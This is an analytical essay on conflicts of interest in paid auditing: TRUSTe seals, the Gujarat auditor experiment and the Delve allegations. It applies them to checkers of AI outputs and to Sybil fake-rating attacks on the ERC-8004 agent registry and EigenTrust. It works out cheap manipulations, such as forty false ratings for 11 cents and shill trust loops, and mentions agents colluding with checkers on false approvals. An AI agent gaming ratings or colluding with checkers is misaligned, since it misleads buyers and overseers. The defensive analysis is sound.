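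Edelman accepts that SiteAdvisor's tests and TRUSTe's rules covered different things, but argues that visitors did not know the rules and took the seal as a general sign of good business practices. That seems plausible for a logo with "trust" in its name. This mismatch also does little to explain why sites with the seal did worse than sites without it, since a seal about an unrelated matter should have had no effect.

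TRUSTe also disputed some of Edelman's four examples of bad members. It said that Maxmoolah and Direct Revenue, whose advertising software was known to install itself without users' consent, had left the programme, and that FunWebProducts had never been certified and was on its public list by mistake. Edelman replied that Maxmoolah had held its seal for at least 13 months and Direct Revenue for at least 8, and that TRUSTe had also listed six nearly identical sites from the owner of FunWebProducts. Even if all seven sites were listed by mistake and were among the 50 untrustworthy ones, removing them would leave 43 untrustworthy sites out of 917, or 4.7%, still nearly twice the rate for other sites.

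In a comment under the reply, Carolyn Hodge of TRUSTe wrote that some companies were no longer in the programme because Edelman had pointed them out. Edelman, an outsider with access to automated tests, had found members that TRUSTe's own procedures had let through.

In 2014, the FTC alleged that TRUSTe had promised to recertify its members every year but had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 to settle the charges.

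### Changing who pays: pollution auditors in Gujarat

Edelman's data cannot show whether TRUSTe would have been stricter if someone other than the websites had paid it. Four economists tested a change of this kind with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes the experiment.

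Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. For the plants in the study, a private auditor visited in three seasons, measured pollutants in the waste water and the air, and sent a report to the regulator. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, and an audit firm could not serve the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor who filed inaccurate reports could lose the right to work, but nobody did much to check the results.

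Before the experiment began, the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the system produced unreliable information. Plants in the comparison group reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit (roughly $480 at the time), but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost about 40,000. At those prices, at least some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

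An auditor in this market could benefit from a good reputation, but mainly among plants, which had reason to prefer lenient auditors. An auditor could therefore improve its reputation by filing false reports. Reputation would have helped the regulator only if the regulator had chosen the auditors or had some way to find out which ones were accurate.

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions that were subject to these private audits. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a treatment group and left the other 240 under the existing system. They changed four things for the treatment plants over the audit years 2009 and 2010.

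1. Each plant had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned to it at random, so it could not look for a lenient one or dismiss a strict one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost of the measurements and a modest profit. The plant paid nothing, and the fee did not depend on the result.
3. Independent engineers measured the pollution again for a random 20% of the auditor's readings. Auditors knew that this could happen but not where or when.
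4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

The engineers came from technical colleges. They measured the same pollutants in the same places by the same methods as the auditor, typically about ten days later. They had plenty of experience because their colleges also audited a more polluting class of plants. For the same reason, the plants in the study could never hire them as auditors, so they had less to gain from a false reading than the auditors did.

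The engineers' readings also looked more like real measurements. For airborne dust in the comparison group, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between 75% and 100% of the legal limit, compared with only 19% of the engineers'. Of the engineers' readings, 59% were above the limit, compared with 7% of the auditors'. Plants knew the date of the auditor's visit in advance, so they could have cleaned up for it and relaxed afterwards. That might explain some of the engineers' readings above the limit, but would not easily explain why so many of the auditors' readings were just below it.

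### What the new arrangement changed

Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also visited a sample of plants in the comparison group. The readings from these visits did not go to the regulator or affect anyone's pay. The researchers could then compare the auditors' readings with the engineers' in both groups. The table combines their estimates for all pollutants.

| | Existing system | New arrangement |
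|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Readings within the limit, according to engineers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |

Auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant under the existing system and about 5% under the new one, a fall of roughly 80%. The 29% understates how badly the old audits worked, because it is a share of all readings, including the many that were within the limit. The engineers found about 44% of readings above the limit, and the auditors concealed roughly two-thirds of those. Under the new system, they concealed about one in seven. Some false reporting continued, as the auditors still reported more dust readings just below the limit than the engineers did.

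Some audit firms worked in both groups at once, 9 of them in the first year and 15 in the second. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself and found that it reported more violations at treatment plants than at comparison plants, so better firms joining the scheme cannot explain the result. The same firm was fairly honest under one contract and much less so under another. A single honesty score for each auditor would hide this difference, and a regulator who knew only a firm's average record could not have told which of its reports to believe.

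The plants in the treatment group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at 408 plants and found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the improvement was in water pollution. The change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. The estimate depends partly on a few comparison plants with extremely high readings. Capping the top 1% of readings reduces the effect to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers found other evidence that the extreme readings were real. Mostly the same colleges took these measurements, so this result also depends on their honesty.

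The dirtiest plants made nearly all the cuts in pollution, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This fits how the regulator enforced the limit. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of its actions against plants that exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% of those against plants that exceeded it by less than half. Plants slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report.

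The experiment cannot show how much each of the four changes contributed, because every treatment plant got all four. The researchers had too few plants to test the changes separately, and they doubt that some would work alone. Auditors could pocket higher pay if nobody checked their work. Re-measurement would have less effect if plants still chose their auditors, since leniency would still bring in business. Random assignment would not help much if the fee were too low to pay for measurements.

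Pay for accuracy began only in the second year, which gives some separate evidence of its effect. When it began, the pollution that auditors reported at plants in the treatment group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the comparison group and to earlier trends. But the researchers did not randomise this change, so something else that happened at the same time could explain the rise. The experiment does not prove that central payment, or any other single element, makes auditors honest.

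Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the whole package cost about $1,300 per plant, including what plants spent on cutting pollution, and brought benefits of about $7,300. They also warn that two years may be too short to reveal every problem, since the engineers might eventually start colluding with the auditors. The scheme ultimately depended on trusting the colleges and the researchers who assigned the auditors, who were all new to this market and had had little time to become corrupt.

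### The allegations against Delve

A more recent dispute concerns auditors who get their work through a software company. Delve, an American start-up, sells AI-based software that helps companies prepare for audits of their security and privacy practices. These audits often lead to a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor assesses how a company protects its customers' data. Business customers often ask for one before signing a contract, and they usually have no part in choosing the auditor.

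In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged on Substack that the company Delve produced fake evidence and wrote auditors' conclusions for "certification mills that rubber stamp reports" (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026). According to Blasting News' *Delve sotto accusa per 'fake compliance'* (2026), the writer was a former customer and claimed that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports used almost the same template, differing only in details such as the client's name, logo and signature.

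Delve denies this. In *Response to Misleading Claims*, it said that customers could choose their own auditor or one from its network of independent, accredited firms, that it did not fake evidence, and that similar wording was to be expected because companies follow the same standards. MIT's student newspaper, The Tech (2026), reported that the founders, Karun Kaushik and Selin Kocalar, called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" in a video on 3 April. Delve also accused the writer of relying on fabricated claims and on screenshots and data taken out of context.

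Several business partners distanced themselves from Delve anyway. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* named three clients, Wispr Flow, Lovable and 11x, that had announced moves to competitors. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed Delve, removed the company from its public portfolio. Observatorio Global UDLAP's *Embattled startup Delve has 'parted ways' with Y Combinator*, a summary of TechCrunch's reporting, adds that Delve dropped some audit firms and offered customers free re-audits, and that its chief executive said it had grown too fast and fallen short. In May 2026, Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A to keep compliance from slowing down* still described the accusations as allegations.

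The similarity of the reports is not conclusive. Honest auditors who use a standard template will also produce similar documents, and hundreds of small software companies may well have similar security arrangements. An auditor with no ties to Delve could provide stronger evidence by taking a random sample of the reports and checking whether the companies really had the controls they described. Free re-audits could provide some of this evidence, but only if Delve did not choose the auditors and somebody published the results for the whole sample.

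Even if Delve's account is correct, its network creates a conflict of interest. The auditors depend on Delve for some of their clients, and Delve competes partly on speed. A slow auditor who finds many problems is less useful to both Delve and the client. The company that reads the SOC 2 report bears the risk that it is false, much as Gujarat's residents did with the pollution audits.

### Which lessons apply to AI outputs

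The conflict of interest applies most directly when an AI company hires a checker and advertises the verdicts. Like the plants in Gujarat, the company pays its own auditor, and a checker that often finds the AI's outputs wrong may lose the contract. If a seal is also easy to get, the companies with the weakest products may have the most reason to buy it.

When users hire the checker, whether they want leniency depends on how they will use the verdict. Someone who wants to know whether an AI-drafted contract protects them has no use for a lenient answer, but may still get one, because a careless checker is cheaper to run and they cannot tell it from a careful one. A consultant who needs a clean citation report to show a client is more like a plant owner, and may well shop around for a checker that finds nothing.

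Random assignment and central payment could also reduce this pressure on AI checkers. An AI company might pay into a fund that randomly assigns a checker to each batch of outputs and pays a fixed fee whatever the verdict. Someone would have to manage the fund and assign the checkers. In Gujarat, the researchers did this themselves with money they had raised for the study, so their results do not show how well the scheme would work if it were run by an industry body that depends on its members.

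Re-measurement is harder to transfer to AI outputs. Another engineer can return to a chimney with the same instrument, and although the pollution may have changed, the average over many visits shows whether an auditor is inventing figures. But some AI outputs, such as legal citations and computer code, are easier to recheck than a chimney because they do not change. For these, a trusted re-check of a random sample could be used to pay checkers for accuracy, much as in Gujarat, provided that the sample and the penalties are large enough to make cheating unprofitable.

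Many other outputs have nothing comparable to measure. If one checker calls an AI-written summary of a patient's treatment options balanced and another calls it misleading, their disagreement does not show which was careless. Paying the first to agree with the second would reward guessing what the second will say. If both are language models trained on similar data, they may also agree because they make the same mistakes. The engineering colleges' measurements could serve as a standard because people had good reason, independent of the auditors' reports, to believe them.

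A single document can contain both kinds of output. If a scheme paid people only for checking the citations in AI-drafted legal briefs accurately, they would have a reason to focus on the citations and skim the argument, where a mistake could harm the client just as much.

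## Fake ratings in the ERC-8004 registry of AI agents

In Gujarat, the researchers had a regulator's backing to assign auditors and send engineers to check them. Nobody has that authority over AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own and now sometimes hire and pay one another over the internet. An agent's owner may know nothing about the agent on the other side of a deal, so some developers use public ratings. ERC-8004 is a standard for recording such ratings on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain and no single company controls. The ledger is public, so researchers can examine every rating in it.

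People from MetaMask, the Ethereum Foundation, Google and Coinbase proposed the ERC-8004 standard in August 2025, according to *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026), a guide from Alchemy, which sells services to blockchain developers. The standard went live on Ethereum in January 2026 and has since spread to more than twenty networks. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) counts more than 550,000 registered agent identities on such blockchain markets by October 2026.

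### Three registries and one rule

The standard defines three registries:

- The *identity registry* gives each agent a number and a link to a file that describes what the agent does and how to reach it. Owners can sell an identity, and its ratings go with it, so a cheat can buy a good record as well as abandon a bad one.
- The *reputation registry* stores ratings, which the standard calls feedback.
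- The *validation registry* is meant for independent checks. An agent asks a named checker to examine a piece of work, and the checker answers with a score from 0 to 100.

A feedback record holds the rated agent's number, the rater's account, a score and up to two tags, such as "uptime" or "quality", for what the score measures. The rater can also link to a file with more detail, including the task and a proof of payment. Raters can withdraw a rating, but it stays visible, and anyone can attach a reply.

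The software lets anyone rate an agent except the agent's owner and operators. But it can only compare account addresses, so an owner can still rate the agent by opening a new account and sending it enough money for the fee.

The first draft of *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) required an agent to authorise each client to leave feedback when it accepted the client's task. A later draft (Ethereum, *ERC-8004*) kept this requirement and limited scores to between 0 and 100, but warned that Sybil attacks would still be possible. The version that went live has neither restriction. Authorisation would have stopped strangers from posting false bad ratings, but it would have done little against false good ones, because an agent's owner could authorise any number of their own accounts.

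The registry has no official score for an agent. Its software can return the average of an agent's ratings, but the user has to choose which raters to include. The standard was designed for other people to build services that judge the raters, for example by starting from raters already trusted or by scoring raters on their past record. Blaming the registry for publishing raw data is therefore a little unfair. But few such services exist yet, and a newcomer who has to choose the right raters needs a way to verify them first.

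### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and rating on the Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains from the registry's launch on each to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 agents and 155,300 ratings. Most of the agents were placeholders. Only 3% of those on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid registration file that listed at least one service.

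The researchers set out four conditions that must hold before anyone can rely on an agent's average score, and concluded that the registry meets none of them.

1. *The scores measure the same thing on the same scale.* Raters have used the same field for percentages, yes-or-no answers and earnings in dollars. Under the single tag "review", some raters on Ethereum apparently scored from 0 to 5 and others from 0 to 100, so a 5 could be the best possible score or nearly the worst.
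2. *A few dishonest raters cannot move the average at will.* The software accepts any score up to 10³⁸, positive or negative, so one rater is enough. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single rating of (n + 1)t − nm moves the average to any target t. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its average to 0.
3. *Each rating reflects a real transaction.* On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of ratings came with neither a proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, 93.8% of raters had never sent a payment by the method that agents normally use. Some of them may have tried a free service or paid from another account, but nothing in the ledger shows that they did.
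4. *Manipulation costs more than it can earn.* The median fee for a rating was 5.5 US cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain and 0.27 cents on Base. Among agents on Base with payments that the researchers could trace, the median agent had received 70 cents, about 259 times the fee. These are tiny sums, though the mean was $16.74, and a cheat would presumably choose an agent that earned more than the median.

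A rating may be based on very little. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026), a page in a public explorer of the registry, shows that an agent on Ethereum received a score of 80 the day after the launch. The rater's whole explanation is "The way they've standardized agent interactions is going to change the industry." The rater praises the standard but doesn't mention any work the agent did.

### How the researchers flagged Sybil raters

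Every rating requires a fee, so a new account needs money before it can rate anyone, and the ledger shows where its first money came from. Xiong and colleagues traced each rater's account to its first funder. If account A first funded B, and B first funded C, they put B and C in the same group. They also joined groups across blockchains when the same account had funded raters on more than one. They ignored funding from smart contracts, programs on the blockchain that can hold and send money, because many unrelated people may use the same one. They then flagged the raters who shared a funder and recalculated every agent's score without them.

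| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Raters | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Raters flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged raters | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents left with no valid rating | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The flag shows that raters' money came from the same place, but it doesn't prove that one person controls them. Many people buy their first cryptocurrency from an exchange, and a large exchange may pay thousands of unrelated customers from one account. Xiong and colleagues describe no step that excludes exchange accounts, and they did not test the method on raters already known to be fake or genuine. In their abstract, they write that the flagged raters "exhibit coordinated Sybil behavior", but when explaining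 the method they call the groups candidates for coordinated campaigns. The second description fits the evidence better. Some of the flagged raters are probably honest, but nobody knows how many.

Some groups behaved in ways that make an innocent explanation much less likely. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 accounts with one funder wrote 21,863 ratings of 312 agents, including 6,295 on their busiest day, and 73% of the ratings were exactly 70. This group produced about three-quarters of all ratings on that blockchain, so the finding for that blockchain does not depend much on how many exchange customers the method flagged by mistake. The accounts might belong to an open and honest automated rating service, but even then a user would be wrong to count them as 20 independent opinions.

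The method can also miss coordinated raters. On Base, a single operator used a smart contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the 80 did nothing afterwards. Because the flag ignores smart contracts, it would not have linked these accounts through their common funder. The researchers found them by tracing the contract's payments back to the person or program that triggered them.

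False ratings did not always raise an agent's score. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain, and barely changed it on Base. On Ethereum, 81% of agents that offered a service had at least one flagged rating, compared with 26% of all rated agents. Owners trying to attract customers would produce this pattern. On Base, however, flagged raters had scored 98.5% of the rated agents that had no link to a registration file. It is hard to see how anyone could have hired those agents, so much of the activity on Base may have had some purpose other than winning customers. Programs that automatically rate everything in a list would also explain it.

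### Forty false ratings for 11 cents

Suppose a bogus checker has 20 honest ratings averaging 2 out of 5. They add up to 40. Its owner adds 40 false ratings of 5, which add up to 200, and the average becomes

(40 + 200) / (20 + 40) = 4.

At the median fee on Base, this costs 40 × $0.0027, or about 11 cents. The same ratings would cost about 17 cents on BNB Smart Chain and $2.20 on Ethereum. If the checker charges $1 per verdict, one extra customer would bring in about nine times the total fee on Base.

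The owner does not need 40 false identities, because one account can rate the same agent repeatedly. Xiong and colleagues found an account on Base that had rated a single agent 1,181 times. The software also does not limit scores to 5, so one high rating can replace the 40. By the formula above, a single rating of 44 (21 × 4 − 20 × 2) raises the average to 4 and costs about a quarter of a cent.

A person reading the individual ratings would notice a 44 among scores out of 5, but an agent that reads only the average would not. Filters help only with the crudest cases. Quicknode's explorer averages only scores from 0 to 100 (Quicknode, 2026), which would exclude the −155,000 but not the 44 or the forty 5s.

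### Raising the price of a false rating

Xiong and colleagues recommend six changes to the standard but did not build or test them. One is a shared test for whether an agent is live, so that search tools can hide placeholders. This would not make a false rating more expensive, but an owner would need a working agent to benefit from one. The other five changes would affect the cost of a false rating more directly.

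**Fixed scales** would give each tag a unit and a range, and the software would reject scores outside that range. The single rating of 44 would no longer work, so the owner would again need forty ratings and 11 cents.

The researchers suggest replacing the average rating with the median, which is the middle score, or with a mean that leaves out the highest and lowest scores. They would also limit how much one rater can contribute. The median resists a single extreme score, but not a majority of false ones. In the example, 21 ratings of 5 would outnumber the 20 honest ratings and make the median 5, for about 6 cents. The limit per rater matters more here, because the owner would then need a separate account for each rating. Each account would add a small fee and some work to open and fund it, but a program can do that work.

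One possible safeguard is to require each rating to refer to a real transaction, such as a payment from the rater to the agent. Raters can already include a proof of payment, but the registry's software does not check it. On Base, flagged raters wrote 92.6% of the ratings with such a proof, the same share as for ratings with no evidence. For the proof to be useful, the software would have to confirm that the money reached the agent's registered account before the rating was submitted.

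Even requiring a verified payment for each rating would deter a checker's competitors much more than its owner. If the checker charges $1, a competitor would have to pay it $40 to post 40 bad ratings. The owner could post 40 good ratings by paying $40 from false accounts to the checker's own account, and would lose only the transaction fees. If an intermediary kept, say, 10% of each payment, the owner would also lose $4.

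**A cost that grows with influence.** Raters might leave a deposit that they lose if someone successfully disputes the rating. With a $1 deposit, the owner in the example would put $40 at risk. But somebody has to decide the disputes, and they would need to know whether a checker's verdicts were right to judge whether it deserved 5 out of 5. As an alternative, the researchers propose giving more weight to raters who have made larger payments. This requires no judge, but an owner could again send money in a circle.

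**Grouping raters by funder**, or by confirmed identity, would let the software limit each group's influence. The software would also block anyone in an owner's group from rating the owner's agent. If the forty false ratings came from one funder and counted as a single 5, the average would rise only from 2 to about 2.1 (45/21). For all forty to count separately, the owner would need forty sources of money that appear unrelated.

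An exchange could provide that appearance. If the rule exempted exchanges, an owner could fund all forty accounts through one of them. Without an exemption, thousands of honest customers of the same exchange might share a single vote. Confirming identities would avoid this problem, but users would have to trust whoever did it.

Zhang and colleagues instead limit how much money false ratings can cost a buyer. In their system, trust between two agents is an amount of money, and a payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller, directly or through other agents. The initial trust comes from a few accounts that everyone assumes to be honest. If honest agents have extended a total of $20 of trust to a cheat's identities, the cheat can put at most $20 of those agents' payments at risk at any time, however many identities it has. The limit held in tests with up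 to 10,000 false identities.

The system charges roughly 4 to 21 cents to approve a common payment, which is a lot when the median paid agent on Base had received 70 cents. It prevents large losses but doesn't show which agents do good work.

### Checkers in the registry

Few of the agents in the study were checkers. Xiong and colleagues sorted agents by the functions claimed in their descriptions, and the category closest to checking, "Security & Risk", covered 1.4% of the agents with a usable description on Base, 0.2% on Ethereum and less than 0.1% on BNB Smart Chain. Many of those agents may assess the risks of cryptocurrency contracts rather than check AI outputs. The study therefore gives no estimate of how often checkers receive fake ratings. It also doesn't show that anyone lost money by trusting a fake rating, since the researchers did not track what buyers did.

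The study does show how easily a checker's owner could fake its ratings in this registry, because a checker would register under the same rules and its raters would pay the same fees. Honest ratings would also be less useful for judging checkers than for judging trading agents. A trading agent's customers can see whether their accounts grew, but checking is a credence good, meaning that customers can't easily judge its quality even after buying it. Quicknode's *Feedback #1* (2026) gives an agent on Base a score of 83 for "accuracy". The rater had reviewed the agent's declared role and registration details and confirmed that it was present and responsive. The task description does not mention comparing any of the agent's outputs with a correct answer.

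The validation registry was supposed to provide better evidence than ratings, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version on the three blockchains. It was still missing from the official deployment in September 2026. Singh reports that its developers had withdrawn it to rework it with secure hardware specialists, and that teams that needed validation were using outside providers.

The checks planned for the registry would verify less than most customers want to know. Secure hardware can prove which program an agent ran, and a cryptographic proof can show that a particular AI model produced a particular output, but neither shows that the output is correct. If a model invents a court case, both methods can still confirm that the model produced the citation. A checker can also rerun the task and compare the results, putting down a deposit that it loses if it answers dishonestly. This would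 expose an agent that never did the work, but a second run of the same model may repeat the same mistake.

In the draft standard, the agent's owner or operator requests the check and names the checker. The registry leaves rewards and penalties to each checking service. An owner could therefore look for a lenient checker, as plants in Gujarat could. In *AgentReputation*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) warn that agents and checkers could collude on false approvals, and recommend random assignment and independent cross-checks. They also propose giving more weight to a record based on expert review than to one based on an automated test.

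Random assignment worked in Gujarat with a list of certified auditors. On an open blockchain, anyone can add any number of checkers to the list. If an owner added 40 fake checkers to a pool of 20 honest ones, a random draw would pick a fake one two times out of three.

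## EigenTrust: reputation that starts from raters already trusted

EigenTrust weights each rater's opinion by how much others trust that rater, starting from a few raters whom somebody chose to trust in advance. *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks* (Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, 2003) introduced the method for file-sharing networks, where people downloaded files from strangers' computers and often received decoys or viruses. The same calculation could rank checkers, using ratings from customers and other checkers.

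### How trust spreads

Each rater scores a checker by subtracting the number of bad results it has had from the number of good ones. Nine good results and two bad ones give a score of 9 − 2 = 7, and negative totals count as 0. EigenTrust then divides each rater's scores by their sum, so that they add up to 1. A rater with scores of 7 and 3 for two checkers gives them 70% and 30% of its trust. Without this step, a dishonest rater could gain outsized influence by reporting a score of a million, much as a single extreme rating can move an average in the ERC-8004 registry.

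The division also loses information. A rater who found every checker mediocre still assigns a full unit of trust, and a checker with a terrible record gets the same 0 as one the rater has never used.

EigenTrust then repeats one update until the numbers stop changing:

t ← (1 − a)Cᵀt + ap

Here t lists the share of all trust that each participant holds. Each row of the table C shows how one rater divides its unit, and Cᵀ swaps the rows and columns of C, so that each row shows what one participant receives. The list p shows how much trust each participant has in advance, and a is a number between 0 and 1. A participant's new trust is the sum of two parts. The first is the trust that others give it, weighted by how much trust they hold and multiplied by 1 − a. The second is its share of the advance trust, multiplied by a. In a simulated network of 1,000 participants, the numbers settled in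 fewer than ten rounds.

We can picture the result as a walk from participant to participant. At each step the walker usually follows one of the current participant's recommendations, but with probability a goes back to a pre-trusted rater. A participant's trust is the fraction of time the walker spends with that participant. Google's PageRank ranked web pages by a similar walk along links.

### A bogus checker and its shills

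Suppose rater P and good checker G trust only each other, and so do bogus checker B and a shill, a false rater that B's owner controls. With a = 0.15, the outcome depends on who is trusted in advance.

| Advance trust | False identities | Trust held by the bogus group |
|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly over everyone | B and one shill | 1/2 (50%) |
| Spread evenly over everyone | B and eight shills | 9/11 (82%) |
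| P alone | B and any number of shills | 0% |
| P alone, but P gives 10% of its trust to a shill | B and any number of shills | about 24% |

In the first two rows, each new shill gets a share of the advance trust, so the owner gains by opening more accounts. In the third, no trust reaches the group, so adding shills doesn't change B's score.

The last row shows that a small mistake by P can have a large effect. Let M be the group's total trust and t_P the trust that P holds. The members pass trust only to one another, so in each round the group keeps 85% of what it has and receives 85% of a tenth of P's:

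M = 0.85M + 0.85 × 0.1 × t_P, which gives M ≈ 0.57 t_P.

P ends up with about 43% of all trust, G with 33%, and the group with about 24%. Trust that enters the group circulates there for several rounds before the update returns it to P, whereas G sends its trust straight back. G still has more trust than B, which has 11%. But if P misplaced about 28% of its trust, the group would hold half of the total.

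A larger a limits the damage. At a = 0.5, the same 10% mistake gives the group only about 6%. But the scores then depend more on P's own opinions and less on what everybody else has learned, which is the reason for collecting other people's ratings.

### Attackers who earn some trust

Kamvar and colleagues tested EigenTrust on small simulated networks with about 60 honest participants, three of them pre-trusted. When 40% of the participants were malicious and vouched for one another, about 87% of downloads were fake without a reputation system and about 10% with EigenTrust. Even with no malicious participants, about 5% of downloads would have been bad, because honest participants sometimes shared bad files by mistake. The result depended on the pre-trusted participants. Without them, malicious participants could greatly increase their trust scores by vouching for one another.

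Attackers did better when they earned trust from honest participants. When they supplied good files half the time, 28% of all downloads were fake. They could also use spies, who supplied only good files and used the trust they earned to vouch for partners who supplied only fakes. With spies, the attackers needed about 400 good uploads to get 5,000 fake files downloaded, compared with more than 1,000 when every attacker mixed good files and fakes. The owner of a bogus code reviewer could copy this by running a cheap citation checker that gives honest results but recommends the code reviewer.

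The simulations also sent 10% of downloads to participants with no trust, because newcomers could otherwise never earn any. An attacker could fill this pool with thousands of new identities and crowd out the honest newcomers. Kamvar and colleagues suggested making each newcomer solve a puzzle that computers of the time could not, such as reading distorted text. AI systems can now solve such puzzles easily, so a fee or an identity check would have to replace them.

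EigenTrust does not address participants who cheat rarely but do great harm, such as one who sends a virus in every hundredth copy of a file. A checker could be accurate on 99 routine contracts and sell a false verdict on the hundredth, and its good ratings would outweigh the bad one.

The results apply only partly to checkers. People who download a song can hear whether it is the right one, but checking is a credence good, whose quality buyers cannot easily judge even after receiving it. The ratings used in the calculation would therefore be much less accurate. EigenTrust also assumes that participants who supply good files give honest ratings. A good checker may be honest and still judge other checkers poorly, especially in fields it does not work in.

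### Why a rule that treats everyone alike fails

Spreading the advance trust evenly seemed fair in the example but gave the worst result. Cheng and Friedman (2005) proved in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* that no useful reputation rule that treats all identities alike can resist Sybil attacks. Such a rule is called symmetric, meaning that swapping two participants' names only swaps their scores. An average of star ratings is symmetric, and so is EigenTrust with evenly spread advance trust. "Useful" excludes rules such as giving everyone the same score, which nobody can manipulate but which gives customers no information.

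In the proof, an attacker copies the honest network by creating one false identity for every real participant and having the false identities rate one another exactly as the real participants do. A symmetric rule cannot distinguish the copy from the original, so it gives the copy of the best checker the same score as the real one. If the attacker makes nine copies of the network, a customer who picks at random among the ten top-rated checkers will pick a false one nine times out of ten. B and its shill had already made such a copy of P and G, which is why they held exactly half of the trust.

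The argument does not depend on how the rule calculates its scores, so a cleverer formula cannot avoid it. It assumes that an attacker can easily create identities and see the pattern of ratings, as is the case on a public blockchain. Copying a large network exactly would take many identities, but the attacker may not need an exact copy. In the lecture slides *Network Economics*, Loiseau (2016) gives a stronger version of the theorem, in which every symmetric rule can be manipulated even if an attacker may add only one identity.

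A rule can avoid the theorem by measuring trust from a chosen starting point. The copied network then gets nothing, because no trust leads to it from the start. But a starting point alone does not make a rule proof against false accounts. Suppose P gives 10% of its trust directly to B and the rest to G. If B rates nobody, EigenTrust sends B's trust back to P, and B holds 4.6% of the total. If B opens one false account and the two trust only each other, B's own share rises to 13.1%. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (Prost, 2026) therefore classifies EigenTrust as limiting Sybil attacks but not as proof against them.

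### Trust as a flow

Some rules with a starting point do stop false identities from raising a score. They score each checker by the chains of trust that lead to it from the start, and they need three properties:

- Making a chain longer never increases the trust it carries. Otherwise an owner could add false identities to the end of a chain and gain from it.
- Splitting a chain into several never produces more trust than the original chain carried.
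- Placing more trust in someone never lowers that person's score.

EigenTrust lacks the first property, because trust can go round a loop between B and its shill and count again on each pass.

One rule that has all three treats trust like water flowing through pipes. Each participant limits how much it trusts each of the others, and a checker's score is the most trust that can flow to it from the starting point without exceeding any limit. If P trusts B up to 5 units and no other honest participant trusts B, then no account that B creates can score more than 5, even if B's accounts claim to trust one another up to a million.

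B can still improve its rank by lowering another checker's score. Suppose P also trusts checker W up to 1 unit, and B trusts W up to 5. W then scores 6, with one unit directly from P and five through B, and ranks above B. If B withdraws its trust, W falls to 1 and B moves ahead with its own score unchanged. Loiseau therefore lists the flow rule as safe for scores but not for ranks. PathRank, which uses only the best single chain from the start to each checker, is safe for both. A checker whose best chain runs through B can never rank above B, so B gains nothing by withdrawing its trust. However, PathRank ignores all the other evidence in a checker's favour.

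Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, call the flow rule safe for ranks as well, but they consider only whether a false identity's own score can rise. They also identify a more serious weakness. B can open 1,000 accounts, each with a score of up to 5. If customers will risk $5 on any account with a score of 5, B can take $5,000 from them, although P trusted B with only $5.

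### AgentValve's shared limit

AgentValve, the payment system by Zhang and colleagues, closes this gap by making all of B's accounts share one limit. A payment takes three steps:

1. The buyer's software finds chains with enough unused trust to cover the price.
2. A program on the blockchain checks the chains, transfers the money and locks the same amount of trust on every link. No other payment can use that trust in the meantime.
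3. The buyer gives feedback. A good rating unlocks the trust and adds new trust, equal to the price, directly from the buyer to the seller. A bad rating permanently removes the locked trust. A neutral rating, or none by the deadline, only unlocks it.

Every chain of trust from an honest buyer to a false account includes a link where an honest person trusts the attacker. Locking prevents two payments from using the same trust on that link at once, so the number of false accounts behind the link makes no difference.

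To test the limit, Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 participants and 1,628 links from Ethereum payments made between January and August 2026. They treated five parts of the network as hostile and attached up to 10,000 false identities to each. The limit held. Under two simpler rules, which counted good ratings or the money behind them, the amount at risk grew in proportion to the number of false identities and reached 10,000 times the limit. Since the limit follows from a mathematical proof, the test mainly confirms that the software works as designed.

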